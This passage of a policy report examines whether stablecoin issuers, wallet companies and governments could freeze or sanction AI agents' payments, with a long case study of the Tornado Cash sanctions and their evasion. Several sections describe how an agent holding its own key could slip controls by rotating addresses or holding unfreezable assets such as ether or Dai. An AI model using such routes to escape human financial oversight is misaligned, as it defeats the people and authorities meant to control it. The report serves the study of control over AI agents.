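Regulators have settled only part of this. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and some stablecoin issuers, finished its main rule on reserves, redemption and custody. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. In June it had proposed that issuers comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Applying Bank Secrecy Act to Stablecoin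 Issuers* (2026). The GENIUS Act itself takes effect on 18 January 2027, and issuers will have to obey lawful orders from then on. The Treasury's more detailed rules would take effect twelve months after it finalizes them, which means mid-2027 at the earliest because the public could comment until 9 June 2026.

### Issuers outside the United States

The Treasury's proposal covers only issuers formed in the United States. A foreign issuer must be technically able to comply with lawful orders if it wants American exchanges to offer its stablecoin. But the proposed duties to run a sanctions programme, check customers and report suspicious activity would not apply to it unless the Treasury extends them. FinCEN has asked the public whether to extend them. A foreign issuer that goes without American exchanges does not have to meet the condition about lawful orders either.

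A foreign issuer may still cooperate with American officials, as Tether does from El Salvador. Tether has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them, since much of its reserve is in US Treasury bills. A smaller issuer with its reserve elsewhere would have less to lose by ignoring them.

According to BlockSec, Hong Kong's stablecoin law requires licensed issuers to prevent money laundering, manage risks, redeem tokens and cooperate with regulators. BlockSec sees freezing there as becoming a legal obligation, where it used to be Tether's choice. That obligation would not bind an issuer that operates elsewhere and never applies for a licence.

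### How long a lawful order takes

In the Wisconsin case, the freeze order came roughly three months after the scammer's first message to the victim, and a judge signed the seizure warrant about four months after that. The freeze succeeded because the scammer had not moved the USDC. In the Thai case, the warrant came 112 days after Tether's freeze. An urgent order need not take this long, since investigators have little reason to hurry once the money is frozen. But the detective ICIJ interviewed had seen court orders reach Circle after the money was gone, and the Drift thieves needed at most about eight hours to move what they stole.

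In an emergency, an American judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes on the day of the request. Somebody still has to trace the money, name the addresses, persuade the judge and deliver the order to the issuer. If the thief moves the money to a new address in the meantime, the order may name the wrong one. The GENIUS Act also recognises orders from federal agencies, so an agency can sometimes act without a judge, but it needs its own legal authority. OFAC's main sanctions power, for example, applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

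Circle could also act faster under its exception for threats to the USDC network, but the example in its policy is a stolen key for creating tokens, not a theft from another platform. A thief who finishes moving stolen USDC within a working day will usually do so before a court acts, so Circle would have to use the discretion in its terms to freeze the money in time. Tether can freeze on a police request alone, once enough of its signers have approved.

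## Could issuers freeze AI agents as a group?

A freeze normally starts with one address linked to a theft, a fraud or a sanctioned owner. To freeze AI agents as a group, Tether or Circle would need a list of the addresses that agents use, and neither company could compile one from a blockchain alone. The ledger records how much an address holds and where it has sent money, but a valid signature looks the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI model decided to make the payment.

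### What an x402 payment leaves on the ledger

Payments made through x402, a standard designed with programs in mind, are hard to use for finding agents because each one appears on the blockchain only as a USDC transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the USDC contract writes two log entries for each payment. One records that the contract accepted the payer's signed authorisation, and the other records the payer, the recipient and the amount. Any app that submits a USDC transfer signed by a customer produces the same two entries, so Xiong and colleagues treat a count of such transfers as an upper limit on the number of x402 payments.

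An observer can narrow the search to transfers that known facilitators submitted, as Ling and colleagues did for Base. Over the 280 days they studied, these x402 payments made up 97 percent of all authorised USDC transfers but less than 6 percent of the value. They averaged 32 cents each, while the other 3.6 million transfers averaged about $204. If Circle treated every signed authorisation as a sign of an agent, most of the money it flagged would therefore have nothing to do with x402. Even the narrower search would include ordinary scripts and miss any agent that sends USDC in a plain transfer.

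### Who could label the addresses?

Wallet companies have the best records. Coinbase and Circle each offer a wallet made for agents, so they know which accounts those are and who opened them. *AI Agent Stablecoin Payments*, by the compliance software company AMLBot, recommends that businesses link every payment to a customer, an agent, the agent's operator, the task and the spending rules then in force. Probably few businesses keep all of these records. A wallet company that did could give a government a fairly reliable list of its own agent accounts, but it would know nothing about agents that use other wallets.

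Facilitators know less about the buyer. A facilitator receives the seller's terms along with the signed payment, so it can tell an x402 purchase from any other transfer. But its customer is the seller, and it may log little more about the buyer than an address that is already public on the ledger.

Owners can also label their agents voluntarily. According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, in August 2025. The registries are meant to help agents from different organisations find one another and decide which to trust. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, registering an agent creates a token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. The file may list a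 wallet, but the standard does not cover payments.

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on the blockchains Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of the entries on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that declared any service, or about 12,000 agents in total. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no file. Of those with a usable description, about a quarter described something other than an agent.

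An issuer would also have trouble finding these agents' money. The registry uses the owner's address as the agent's payment address until the owner changes it, so a freeze could lock a person's savings along with the agent's budget. Several agents can also share one payment address. Other agents work through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents, in which a shared contract holds the customer's payment until the job is done and then pays the agent at an address recorded for that job. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between those addresses and the ones in the registry, so freezing every registered wallet would have missed all of them. If Circle froze the shared contract instead, it would lock the money of every customer and agent with an unfinished job.

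A freeze based on the registry would also affect the owners who had been most open about their agents, giving others good reason not to register. Mandatory checks might work better. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) includes "Know Your Agent", a name that echoes the checks banks make on their customers, among the ways to keep such software accountable. Requiring wallet companies and exchanges to make such checks would improve their lists, but would not cover an agent that holds its own key and avoids those companies.

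### Half a million addresses against 341

Even if Circle treated every x402 payer as an agent, freezing them all would mean blacklisting the 491,587 paying addresses that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. Wu and colleagues found that Circle had blacklisted 341 addresses on Ethereum up to August 2025.

491,587 ÷ 341 ≈ 1,442

Base had about 1,400 x402 payers for every address Circle had ever frozen on Ethereum. This ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because the two counts come from different blockchains and different periods. It falls to about 600 with Bitquery's count of 808 blacklisted USDC addresses a year later. Tether freezes far more addresses than Circle, but even Tether would need 118 years to freeze all the x402 payers on Base at its 2025 pace.

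The freeze functions in both companies' contracts take one address at a time, so Circle would have to make about half a million entries. The network fees would total only $500 to $1,200 if each entry cost as much as an x402 payment on Base. Examining the evidence would cost far more, because it would take more than 8,000 hours at one minute per address, and a minute is not long enough to find out who owns an address.

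A group freeze would also include many mistakes. If Circle released addresses at Tether's rate of about 12 percent, it would eventually have to unfreeze about 58,000 of them. The rate would probably be higher because nobody would have checked each address before freezing it.

The ratio overstates the difficulty in one way, because a few operators control many of the addresses. The 112 busiest payers made more than half of the payments on Base. When Ling and colleagues grouped the addresses by operator, they found that just three operators made more than half. Three addresses also received more than half of all payments, so Circle could have blocked those payments by blacklisting three addresses. But the biggest operators mostly moved money among their own addresses, so blocking them would have sharply cut the number of payments without stopping many independent agents.

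The 30 known facilitators are another small group, and they submitted payments from just 129 addresses. Blacklisting those addresses would achieve little, because the facilitator is neither the payer nor the recipient. To stop payments through facilitators, Circle or a government would have to persuade them to refuse the payments.

Freezing the agents' addresses would be harder than the ratio suggests because agents can create new ones for free. The 491,587 addresses had all made payments already, and nearly three quarters of them were active on only one day, so many are probably empty. Circle would have to keep adding new addresses to the list for as long as the agents kept running, and it would add each one only after it had started to trade.

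New addresses need money, so investigators can trace the deposits that fund them. On Solana, a single funder made the first deposit to 57 percent of the 227,133 paying addresses. Freezing a funder's address before it passes the money on could stop many agents at once, but the issuer would first have to make sure the funder wasn't an exchange or wallet company with thousands of unrelated customers.

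### Four ways to stop many agents

Wallet companies and facilitators could also act against many agents at once. An issuer could go further than freezing addresses and pause its whole token.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer freezes named addresses | Minutes to hours after a request, but finding the addresses often takes weeks | One token at those addresses, including in self-custody | Low if each address has one owner, high if it pools many people's money |
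| Wallet companies suspend agent accounts | As fast as they can update their own systems | Every asset in their wallets, and nothing outside them | Owners of well-behaved agents lose access |
| Facilitators refuse service | Immediate for new payments | x402 purchases from sellers that use them | Sellers lose income, and people's software stops working |
| Issuer pauses the token | One transaction, after the company's internal approvals | Every holder of that token on one blockchain | Nobody there can move the token |

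Wallet companies have the advantage of knowing which accounts belong to agents. BlockSec's whitepaper *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) says Coinbase's user agreement lets it suspend accounts, stop customers from sending assets and terminate transactions. But owners who choose these wallets have mostly accepted such controls, so suspension is more useful against an agent that has malfunctioned or been tricked than against one whose owner wants it to keep paying.

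Facilitators can refuse agents that hold their own keys, because the seller chooses the facilitator. Coinbase says its service has processed more than 100 million payments on Base and Solana, worth $28 million. Nothing in a signed payment identifies the buyer as an AI agent, so Coinbase could not simply add agents to its sanctions screening. It would have to refuse either long lists of addresses or all buyers.

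Sellers can also change facilitators quickly. In *How We Replaced Our x402 Payment Facilitator in a Single Afternoon*, a developer writing as whiteknightonhorse recounts that Coinbase rejected the business's identity documents three times, just as the business needed to start paying for the service. The business then moved its payments, about 869 a day, elsewhere. If all 30 facilitators refused at once, sellers would have to check and submit payments themselves. That takes more work, and many small sellers might give up, so a joint refusal could shrink the market considerably without closing it.

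### Pausing a token

A pause would avoid the identification problem, because it stops everyone's transfers. For USDC, only the address with the "pauser" role can pause the token, and Circle controls that role. For USDT on Ethereum, the source code that Alchemy reproduces lets the contract's owner pause the token, and the owner is the same Tether address that freezes accounts. Neither a court nor a government can pause either token without its issuer.

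While USDC is paused, nobody can transfer it, and Circle's approved entities can neither create nor destroy it. Circle reserves the power to pause it for emergencies. Pausing USDT also stops transfers, but Tether can still create tokens and destroy the tokens it holds.

Ordinary holders would keep their balances but be unable to use them. Companies could not pay staff in the token, borrowers could not repay loans in it, and families could not spend money sent by relatives abroad. Holders also could not return tokens to the issuer for dollars. Exchanges could let customers keep trading balances recorded in the exchanges' own databases, but could not process token withdrawals. The price would probably fall as people tried to sell.

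Ethereum alone carried about $48 billion of USDC and $99 billion of USDT in February 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. Because each blockchain has its own contract, Circle could pause USDC on Base, where most x402 payments take place, without pausing it on Ethereum. That would still lock up everyone's USDC on Base to stop payments that averaged less than $160,000 a day, much of it circular. Issuers also have a financial reason to avoid a pause. Tether keeps the income from reserves that Fortune puts at around $187 billion, and it would lose that income if customers redeemed their tokens because they no longer trusted that they could move them.

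A short pause might have a narrower use in stopping holders from moving their tokens before a freeze. In earlier cases, some addresses were emptied between the decision to freeze them and the freeze itself. Both contracts let the issuer edit its blacklist while transfers are stopped, so it could pause the token, freeze a set of addresses and then lift the pause. The issuer would still need the list of addresses, and every other holder on that blockchain would be unable to transfer the token during the pause.

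Issuers could also change a token's rules. Circle can replace its contract's code, and Tether's contract can pass transfers to a successor contract. Circle could switch off signed authorisations, which would break x402 in its usual form but not plain transfers. But Coinbase's facilitator also supports Permit2, another way of authorising token payments, so developers could probably adapt. The businesses behind the other $728 million of authorised transfers on Base would lose a function they rely on.

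A more drastic change would let only addresses with an identified owner move the token. The issuer would then not need to recognise agents, but unidentified holders would have to register before they could spend their own money. A registered owner could still let an agent use their key.

### Legal grounds

Issuers have made most of their freezes without a public legal order. Wu and colleagues could match only 41 of the 2,113 frozen Ethereum addresses in their main sample to the American sanctions list, and another 139 to court records. Public records leave out sealed cases and informal police requests, so some of the other freezes will have had a legal basis. Still, an issuer that suspected a group of agents of crime could probably freeze their addresses under its own terms, and the owners would have to sue to get the money back.

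Forcing an unwilling issuer to act would be harder. An order to freeze all AI agents would lack the "reasonable particularity" that the *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires. An order to pause all USDC on Base would identify the tokens exactly, but a judge would have to justify blocking the property of every other holder.

The Act defines a person as an individual, a company, a trust or another business entity. An AI agent is none of these, so it cannot be a party to a case or appeal a freeze. Its tokens can still be frozen, because a judge addresses the order to the issuer and identifies the tokens, even if nobody knows who owns them. The deployer can object, but would have to admit to a connection with the agent.

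The Act also leaves in place the Treasury's existing authority to block transactions in dollar stablecoins. The main sanctions power requires a foreign interest in the property, so it could cover an agent that earns money for North Korea. It could not, by itself, cover an agent that a developer in Ohio had lost control of.

Sanctions law gives companies a reason to act before an order arrives. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) consider an American company whose agent pays a sanctioned wallet during a routine purchase. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on the company even if nobody there knew about the payment. Criminal charges require a knowing or wilful violation, though a company that deliberately avoids screening may count as having known. The lawyers leave open whether software can consent to be someone's legal agent. They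 expect the authorities to look at who controlled the payment, who could have known of the risk and who benefited.

On those tests, the deployer is the first candidate for liability if it funded the wallet, set the agent's objectives and limits, or gained from the transaction. A wallet provider may be liable if it holds keys, signs transactions, enforces spending rules or fails to screen. An issuer may be liable because it can freeze and destroy tokens. People who run a smart contract face the most risk if they can still control its transactions, and less if nobody can change the code. These are predictions by lawyers who advise such companies, written before any enforcement action over an agent's payment.

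This liability gives every company in the chain a reason to screen for sanctioned wallets, but it does not require any of them to find out whether a payer is an AI. Enforcing it also depends on finding a responsible person or firm. Gong assumes that every agent has a human or an institution as its legal principal, which is nearly always true for company-run wallets. If the deployer has died, disappeared or stayed anonymous, the authorities can act only against the money, and they have to trace and name the agent's addresses one by one.

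## What did the Tornado Cash sanctions achieve?

When an AI agent's deployer has disappeared, the authorities have nobody to charge or give orders to. The US Treasury faced a similar problem in August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, many of which nobody could change or switch off. Tornado Cash was a mixer, a service that pools deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to the deposit behind it. Although it did not involve AI, its case is the best test so far of sanctions against software that holds money without an operator, because the ledger records every deposit and withdrawal before and after the sanctions.

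### A mixer that nobody runs

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. Each pool accepted deposits of a single size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether, so that the amount could not link a withdrawal to a particular deposit. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains the procedure. The depositor's software generates a random secret, and the deposit records only a scrambled version of it. For a withdrawal, the software produces a cryptographic proof that the user has the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays the same amount to a new address.

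Tornado Cash's privacy depends on how many people have money in the same pool. If a thousand people have money in the 1-ether pool, an observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a withdrawal. Careless users make guessing easier. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2022) linked deposits to withdrawals through habits such as reusing an address, which reduced the effective number of possible depositors behind a withdrawal on Ethereum by 27 percent on average.

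At first the developers could update the pools. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, recounts that they gave up this power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools, so a pool will pay out on a valid proof for as long as Ethereum runs. Circle, by contrast, can replace the code behind USDC.

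Some parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. Holders of the TORN token can vote on optional features, and a separate contract keeps a register of relayers, who submit withdrawals for users and pay the network fee in exchange for a cut. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, reports that an attacker gained full control of the voting in May 2023. This control did not let the attacker change the pools.

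### The Treasury's case

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), published on 8 August, states that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. According to the Treasury, this included more than $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group laundered from the largest cryptocurrency theft then known, as well as at least $96 million from the Harmony bridge theft and $7.8 million from the Nomad bridge theft.

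Those three sums add up to about $559 million, or 8 percent of the $7 billion. That total seems to be close to everything that ever went through the mixer, lawful or not. Wang and colleagues counted deposits of 3.54 million ether by October 2022, which comes to $7 billion at about $2,000 each, well within the range of ether's price in those years. They traced 194,448 ether, 5.5 percent of the deposits, to addresses labelled in public databases as belonging to attackers or scammers. This is a minimum, since most criminals' addresses have no label. The appeals court cited an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to all mixers in 2022 was linked to money laundering.

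The legal basis for the sanctions was an executive order against people who materially support foreign cyberattacks that threaten the United States. Officials complained that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against launderers. By then nobody could add controls to the pools, although the developers could have screened users of their website.

The sanctions notice from OFAC (2022) named the Tornado Cash website and a list of Ethereum addresses, including 37 smart contracts. In November, OFAC replaced the designation with one that covered 53 addresses and added North Korea's weapons programme as a reason for the sanctions. OFAC now described Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, other developers and the organisation of TORN voters. It never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

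The designation prohibited Americans from dealing with the mixer, though OFAC let people with money in the pools apply for a licence to withdraw it. The ban also covered people with lawful reasons for privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of those who later sued, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

### The companies in between

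Nobody could block a Tornado Cash pool the way a bank blocks a sanctioned account, so the sanctions had to work through companies that stood between the pools and their users.

Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses. Tether did not freeze USDT there, because it did not yet freeze sanctioned addresses voluntarily. Most users deposited ether, which neither company controls, so the difference affected the companies' reputations more than it affected the mixer.

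The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so ordinary users lost the pages they used to make deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues report that major wallets disabled access or displayed warnings, and that node providers, the companies that pass requests from wallets to the blockchain, refused to forward calls to the contracts. Some exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. Well-known developers and auditors distanced themselves from the project, which made using it look disreputable as well as risky.

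None of this changed the contracts, which people could still use if they had suitable software and their own connection to Ethereum. Those requirements excluded most casual users. Cristodaro and colleagues consider these channels decisive, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

### Block producers who left transactions out

A withdrawal from a Tornado Cash pool takes effect only when someone includes it in a block. Before the sanctions, Ethermine, then the largest mining pool, had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than anyone else. Wang and colleagues found that it completely stopped processing them after the announcement.

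In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, and several parties began to share the work of producing a block. Builders choose and order the transactions. Relays check the finished blocks and forward the builders' offers to a randomly chosen validator, the proposer. The proposer accepts an offer based on its price and the builder's identity, without seeing the transactions in the block. Any of these parties can keep a transaction out of a particular block.

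Whoever leaves a sanctioned transaction out of one block cannot easily keep it out of the next. *SoK* (2022), a survey of defences against abuses of transaction ordering, reported a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. For this reason, *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) treats censorship on Ethereum as added delay rather than permanent exclusion. The delay stays short as long as control over blocks keeps passing between independent parties.

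The filters also let through some transactions involving sanctioned addresses. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) reports that this happened at every relay, including those that had promised to follow the sanctions. When OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022, the relay Flashbots did not update its list until 10 November. Apart from such gaps, the compliant relays were largely reliable.

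On 17 August 2023, a year after the sanctions began, a federal district court in Texas upheld them. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Several large builders had included them until then. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders had been waiting to find out whether the sanctions were lawful.

From then until early December, one company, Titan Builder, built nearly all of the large builders' blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. It had produced 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since February. A user whose transaction only Titan would accept had to wait about ten blocks on average, or roughly two minutes, a delay thieves can tolerate. After the ruling, the share of all blocks that contained a Tornado Cash transaction fell by about 0.18 percentage points, which could be chance. With Titan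 and a smaller firm, Faith Builder, excluded, the share fell by 0.79 points.

Brownworth and colleagues call the mixer's position precarious because it depended heavily on Titan. If Titan had also stopped including the mixer's transactions, users would have had to rely on small builders or validators who assemble their own blocks, and would have waited longer. But blocking the mixer completely would have required all of these builders and validators, including those outside the United States, to refuse its transactions.

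Proposers changed their behavior less than builders did. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40 percent of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. Fees were 15 to 23 percent lower in the blocks with those transactions, and the economists infer from this that the large proposers acted on principle. The lower fees are evidence against the idea that users paid extra to have their transactions included. However, a proposer that always took the highest-paying block on offer, without checking its contents, would behave the same way.

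It may become harder for block builders to omit transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a rule under which a builder who keeps leaving out valid transactions would lose the entire reward for the block. It estimates that this would make sustained censorship about ten times as expensive as earlier proposals would.

### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

Six Tornado Cash users, including Joseph Van Loon, brought the Texas case that the Treasury won in August 2023. They appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won on 26 November 2024.

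The main American sanctions law, passed in 1977, covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign person, that the pool contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The Treasury needed to win on all three points, but the court examined only whether the contracts were property.

The Supreme Court had ruled earlier in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, so the Fifth Circuit looked for the best reading of the 1977 law instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the Treasury. The law doesn't define property, so the court relied on dictionaries and older cases. It concluded that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner normally has the right to exclude others.

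The pool contracts failed this test because, after the 2020 ceremony, nobody could change them, remove them or stop anyone from using them. Willett noted that even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The court answered that everything else in that definition is something people can own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. A contract needs at least two parties, and a depositor deals only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. The court also held that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools are tools that people use to provide one.

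The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, arguing that Tornado Cash profited from them, but the court found no evidence that it did. Relayers and some TORN holders collected fees through the changeable contracts, but the pools' creators earned nothing from the pools themselves.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the reasoning doesn't clearly extend to contracts that somebody can change. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and whether it had an interest in the pools. A similar case was then pending before another appeals court, which could have disagreed. The judges also did not hold that stolen ether stops being property when a thief puts it in a pool. Lazarus Group had been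 sanctioned separately before Tornado Cash was, and those sanctions remained in place.

Awkwardly, the ruling lets developers gain legal protection for their software by giving up the ability to fix it. The judges accepted that uncontrollable technology has "real-world downsides" and left it to Congress to change the law.

### The delisting and the developers

On 18 March 2025 the Treasury asked the district court to pause the case while it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, which it did on 21 March. It argued that the delisting gave the users everything they had asked for and left the court nothing to decide. The users objected that the Treasury could simply sanction the mixer again. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) interprets the delisting as an attempt to avoid a broader ruling and keep as much discretion as possible. In late April the district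 court still declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The delisting did not help the developers. Sanctions remained on one of the founders personally and on other mixers, such as Blender.io and Sinbad.io. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) had already noted that people are always involved, and that the authorities could still pursue them even if they could not sanction a technology.

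Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev within days of the original sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2023 American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, conspiring to violate sanctions, and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm stood trial alone in New York, and in August 2025 the jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and the law allowed prosecutors to retry him on the other two charges.

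Prosecutors have had a clearer success against Bitcoin Fog, a mixer whose operator took custody of customers' bitcoin. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator, Roman Sterlingov, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough. Storm never held the deposits in the pools, so Sterlingov's conviction does not settle whether someone who writes and promotes such software is transmitting money.

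### How far use fell

Three groups of researchers counted deposits and withdrawals before and after the sanctions.

| Study | What it compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Daily deposits on Ethereum before the sanctions and up to 1 October 2022 | About 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum from January 2020 to the sanctions, and from then to December 2023 | 72% |
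| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon before the sanctions and within a month of them | More than 90% |

The third figure depends on a high starting point. Cristodaro and colleagues give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, but they also count only 201,751 deposits in the four ether pools from their launch to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, the pools would have reached that total in about a year, and they had been running for more than two and a half years when the Treasury imposed the sanctions. The 3,800 is more likely a peak than an average. Brownworth and colleagues found an average of 1,184 deposits a week before the sanctions and 307 after, which fits the total much better.

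Use of Tornado Cash collapsed on three blockchains in the week the sanctions were announced, and TORN lost about 60 percent of its market value within a few days. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen steeply in the months before, but a decline over months would not explain such a sudden drop in use. None of the studies had a comparable unsanctioned mixer as a control, as Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge.

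Users also withdrew their money quickly. Wang and colleagues found that 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ether on the day the sanctions were announced, and that 671 addresses withdrew another 170,826 ether by 1 October. Each departure left fewer users to hide among, which made the mixer less useful to those who stayed and gave them a reason to leave.

Some users kept depositing. Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses put 47,057 ether into the pools, worth $62.6 million at the time. That averages about 97 ether, or $129,000, per address.

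### The money that came back

Later data show a partial recovery, which tends not to be visible in the weekly transaction counts. Wang and colleagues report that the pools had received 3.54 million ether by October 2022, and totals from Cristodaro and colleagues imply about 4.68 million by June 2025. Users therefore deposited about 1.14 million ether in the 32 months between the two counts, worth $1.5 billion at the October 2022 price of $1,330. Some of this is the same ether deposited more than once.

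| Period | Average deposits per day |
|---|---|
| Launch to the sanctions | about 3,600 ether |
| First eight weeks after the sanctions | about 870 ether |
| October 2022 to June 2025 | about 1,150 ether |

The value of deposits settled at roughly a third of its earlier average. The amount held in the pools recovered more than deposits did. It fell from more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions to about 88,000 in October 2022, then rose to about 148,000 by June 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues write that balances kept falling through 2025, but this contradicts their own table of deposits and withdrawals. Brownworth and colleagues also found that balances rose in 2023.

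The delisting itself seems to have made little difference. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a limited rebound in one place and none in another. Their data end three months after the delisting, which is early to judge its effect.

These depositors are harder to identify. Only 75 of the 487 addresses that deposited in the first weeks had used the mixer before, but a returning user can easily create a new address. More than 85 percent of the ether withdrawn in those weeks went through an intermediate address before it reached an exchange or trading platform. Wang and colleagues suspect the users were trying to get around the platforms' screening.

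Large depositors were no more likely than small ones to stay away. Deposits of 100 ether made up about 20 percent of all deposits to the ether pools both before and after October 2022. In 2023 the smaller pools refilled first, and Brownworth and colleagues suggest that ordinary users still found the mixer attractive. By June 2025, however, the 100-ether pool held about 129,000 ether, up from 75,000. People who deposit 100 ether at a time are either wealthy or handling somebody else's money.

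Some people who used Tornado Cash after the sanctions did so legally. The sanctions applied mainly to Americans, so a German could use the pools without violating them. Some activity would therefore have continued even with perfect compliance, and the ledger doesn't show users' nationalities.

### Would sanctions deter an AI agent?

The Tornado Cash sanctions deterred people and companies that had something to lose by violating them. Exchanges, wallet makers and most ordinary users stopped dealing with the service within weeks, although few of them had any connection with North Korea. The code kept running, and anyone who accepted the legal risk or lived outside the reach of US law could still use it with some inconvenience.

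Most AI agents would fall in the first group, because somebody who fears prosecution is responsible for them. If OFAC listed a service that agents commonly use, Coinbase and Circle would block payments to it from their agent wallets, and companies would tell their agents to avoid it. An agent with its own key and a deployer who doesn't care about the law would behave like the determined users. The prosecutions may discourage people from deploying such agents, since Pertsev and Storm both faced trial years after giving up control of the pools.

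If nobody controls the agent, there is no one to threaten with prison. But the agent still deals with companies that can be prosecuted, and it needs more from them than a mixer does. A mixer's pool contract needs only Ethereum and one block builder willing to include its transactions, while an agent also needs a computer to run on, access to an AI model and sellers who will accept its money.

An agent that earns money from customers is more vulnerable to sanctions than one that steals, because it has honest customers to lose. Americans could not legally pay an agent at a sanctioned address, and companies elsewhere might refuse to pay it in order to keep their American business. The agent would lose its honest customers first, as Tornado Cash did.

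An agent would be a harder target in other ways. The pools had to stay at their published addresses, so a relay whose list was two days out of date still caught nearly everything. An agent can move to a new address in seconds, and each one would have to be added to the list. Listing an agent could also hurt bystanders. The Fifth Circuit worried that people might become liable for receiving money through Tornado Cash without their consent, and a listed agent could also send people money without their consent.

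*Van Loon* would probably not protect the agent. Thousands of computers run the pool contracts, and shutting down any one of them would not stop the code. An agent's program runs on particular machines whose owners can unplug them, like the vending machine in the opinion. The agent's ether is also property in the ordinary sense, because whoever has the key can keep everyone else from spending it. The Treasury would still have to show a foreign interest in that ether.

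## What money can no issuer freeze, and where can it still be stopped?

Most Tornado Cash users deposited ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. To avoid a freeze, an AI agent could keep its savings in ether, bitcoin, or a stablecoin run by smart contracts rather than a company. But people can still interfere with several of these assets, and all of them are less convenient than USDC for paying bills.

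### Stablecoins from smaller companies

An agent gains little protection from freezes by moving from USDC to a smaller company's stablecoin. Ripple, which issues RLUSD, and World Liberty Financial, which offers USD1, both froze tokens about two hours after thieves began to empty the Binance exchange on 29 October 2026.

The USD1 contract lets the token's issuer, BitGo, move tokens out of a wallet without the holder's signature. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports that BitGo took 27,824,039 USD1 from a wallet linked to the thieves and sent them to Binance's recovery account. Tether has to destroy frozen USDT and create new tokens to get the same result, and Circle says it cannot do that.

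### Stablecoins run by contracts

Nobody can freeze the stablecoin Dai at a particular address, because the Dai contract has no blacklist. People create Dai by locking up other assets in smart contracts. Most of these assets must be worth well over the Dai created against them, and the contracts auction them if they lose too much value.

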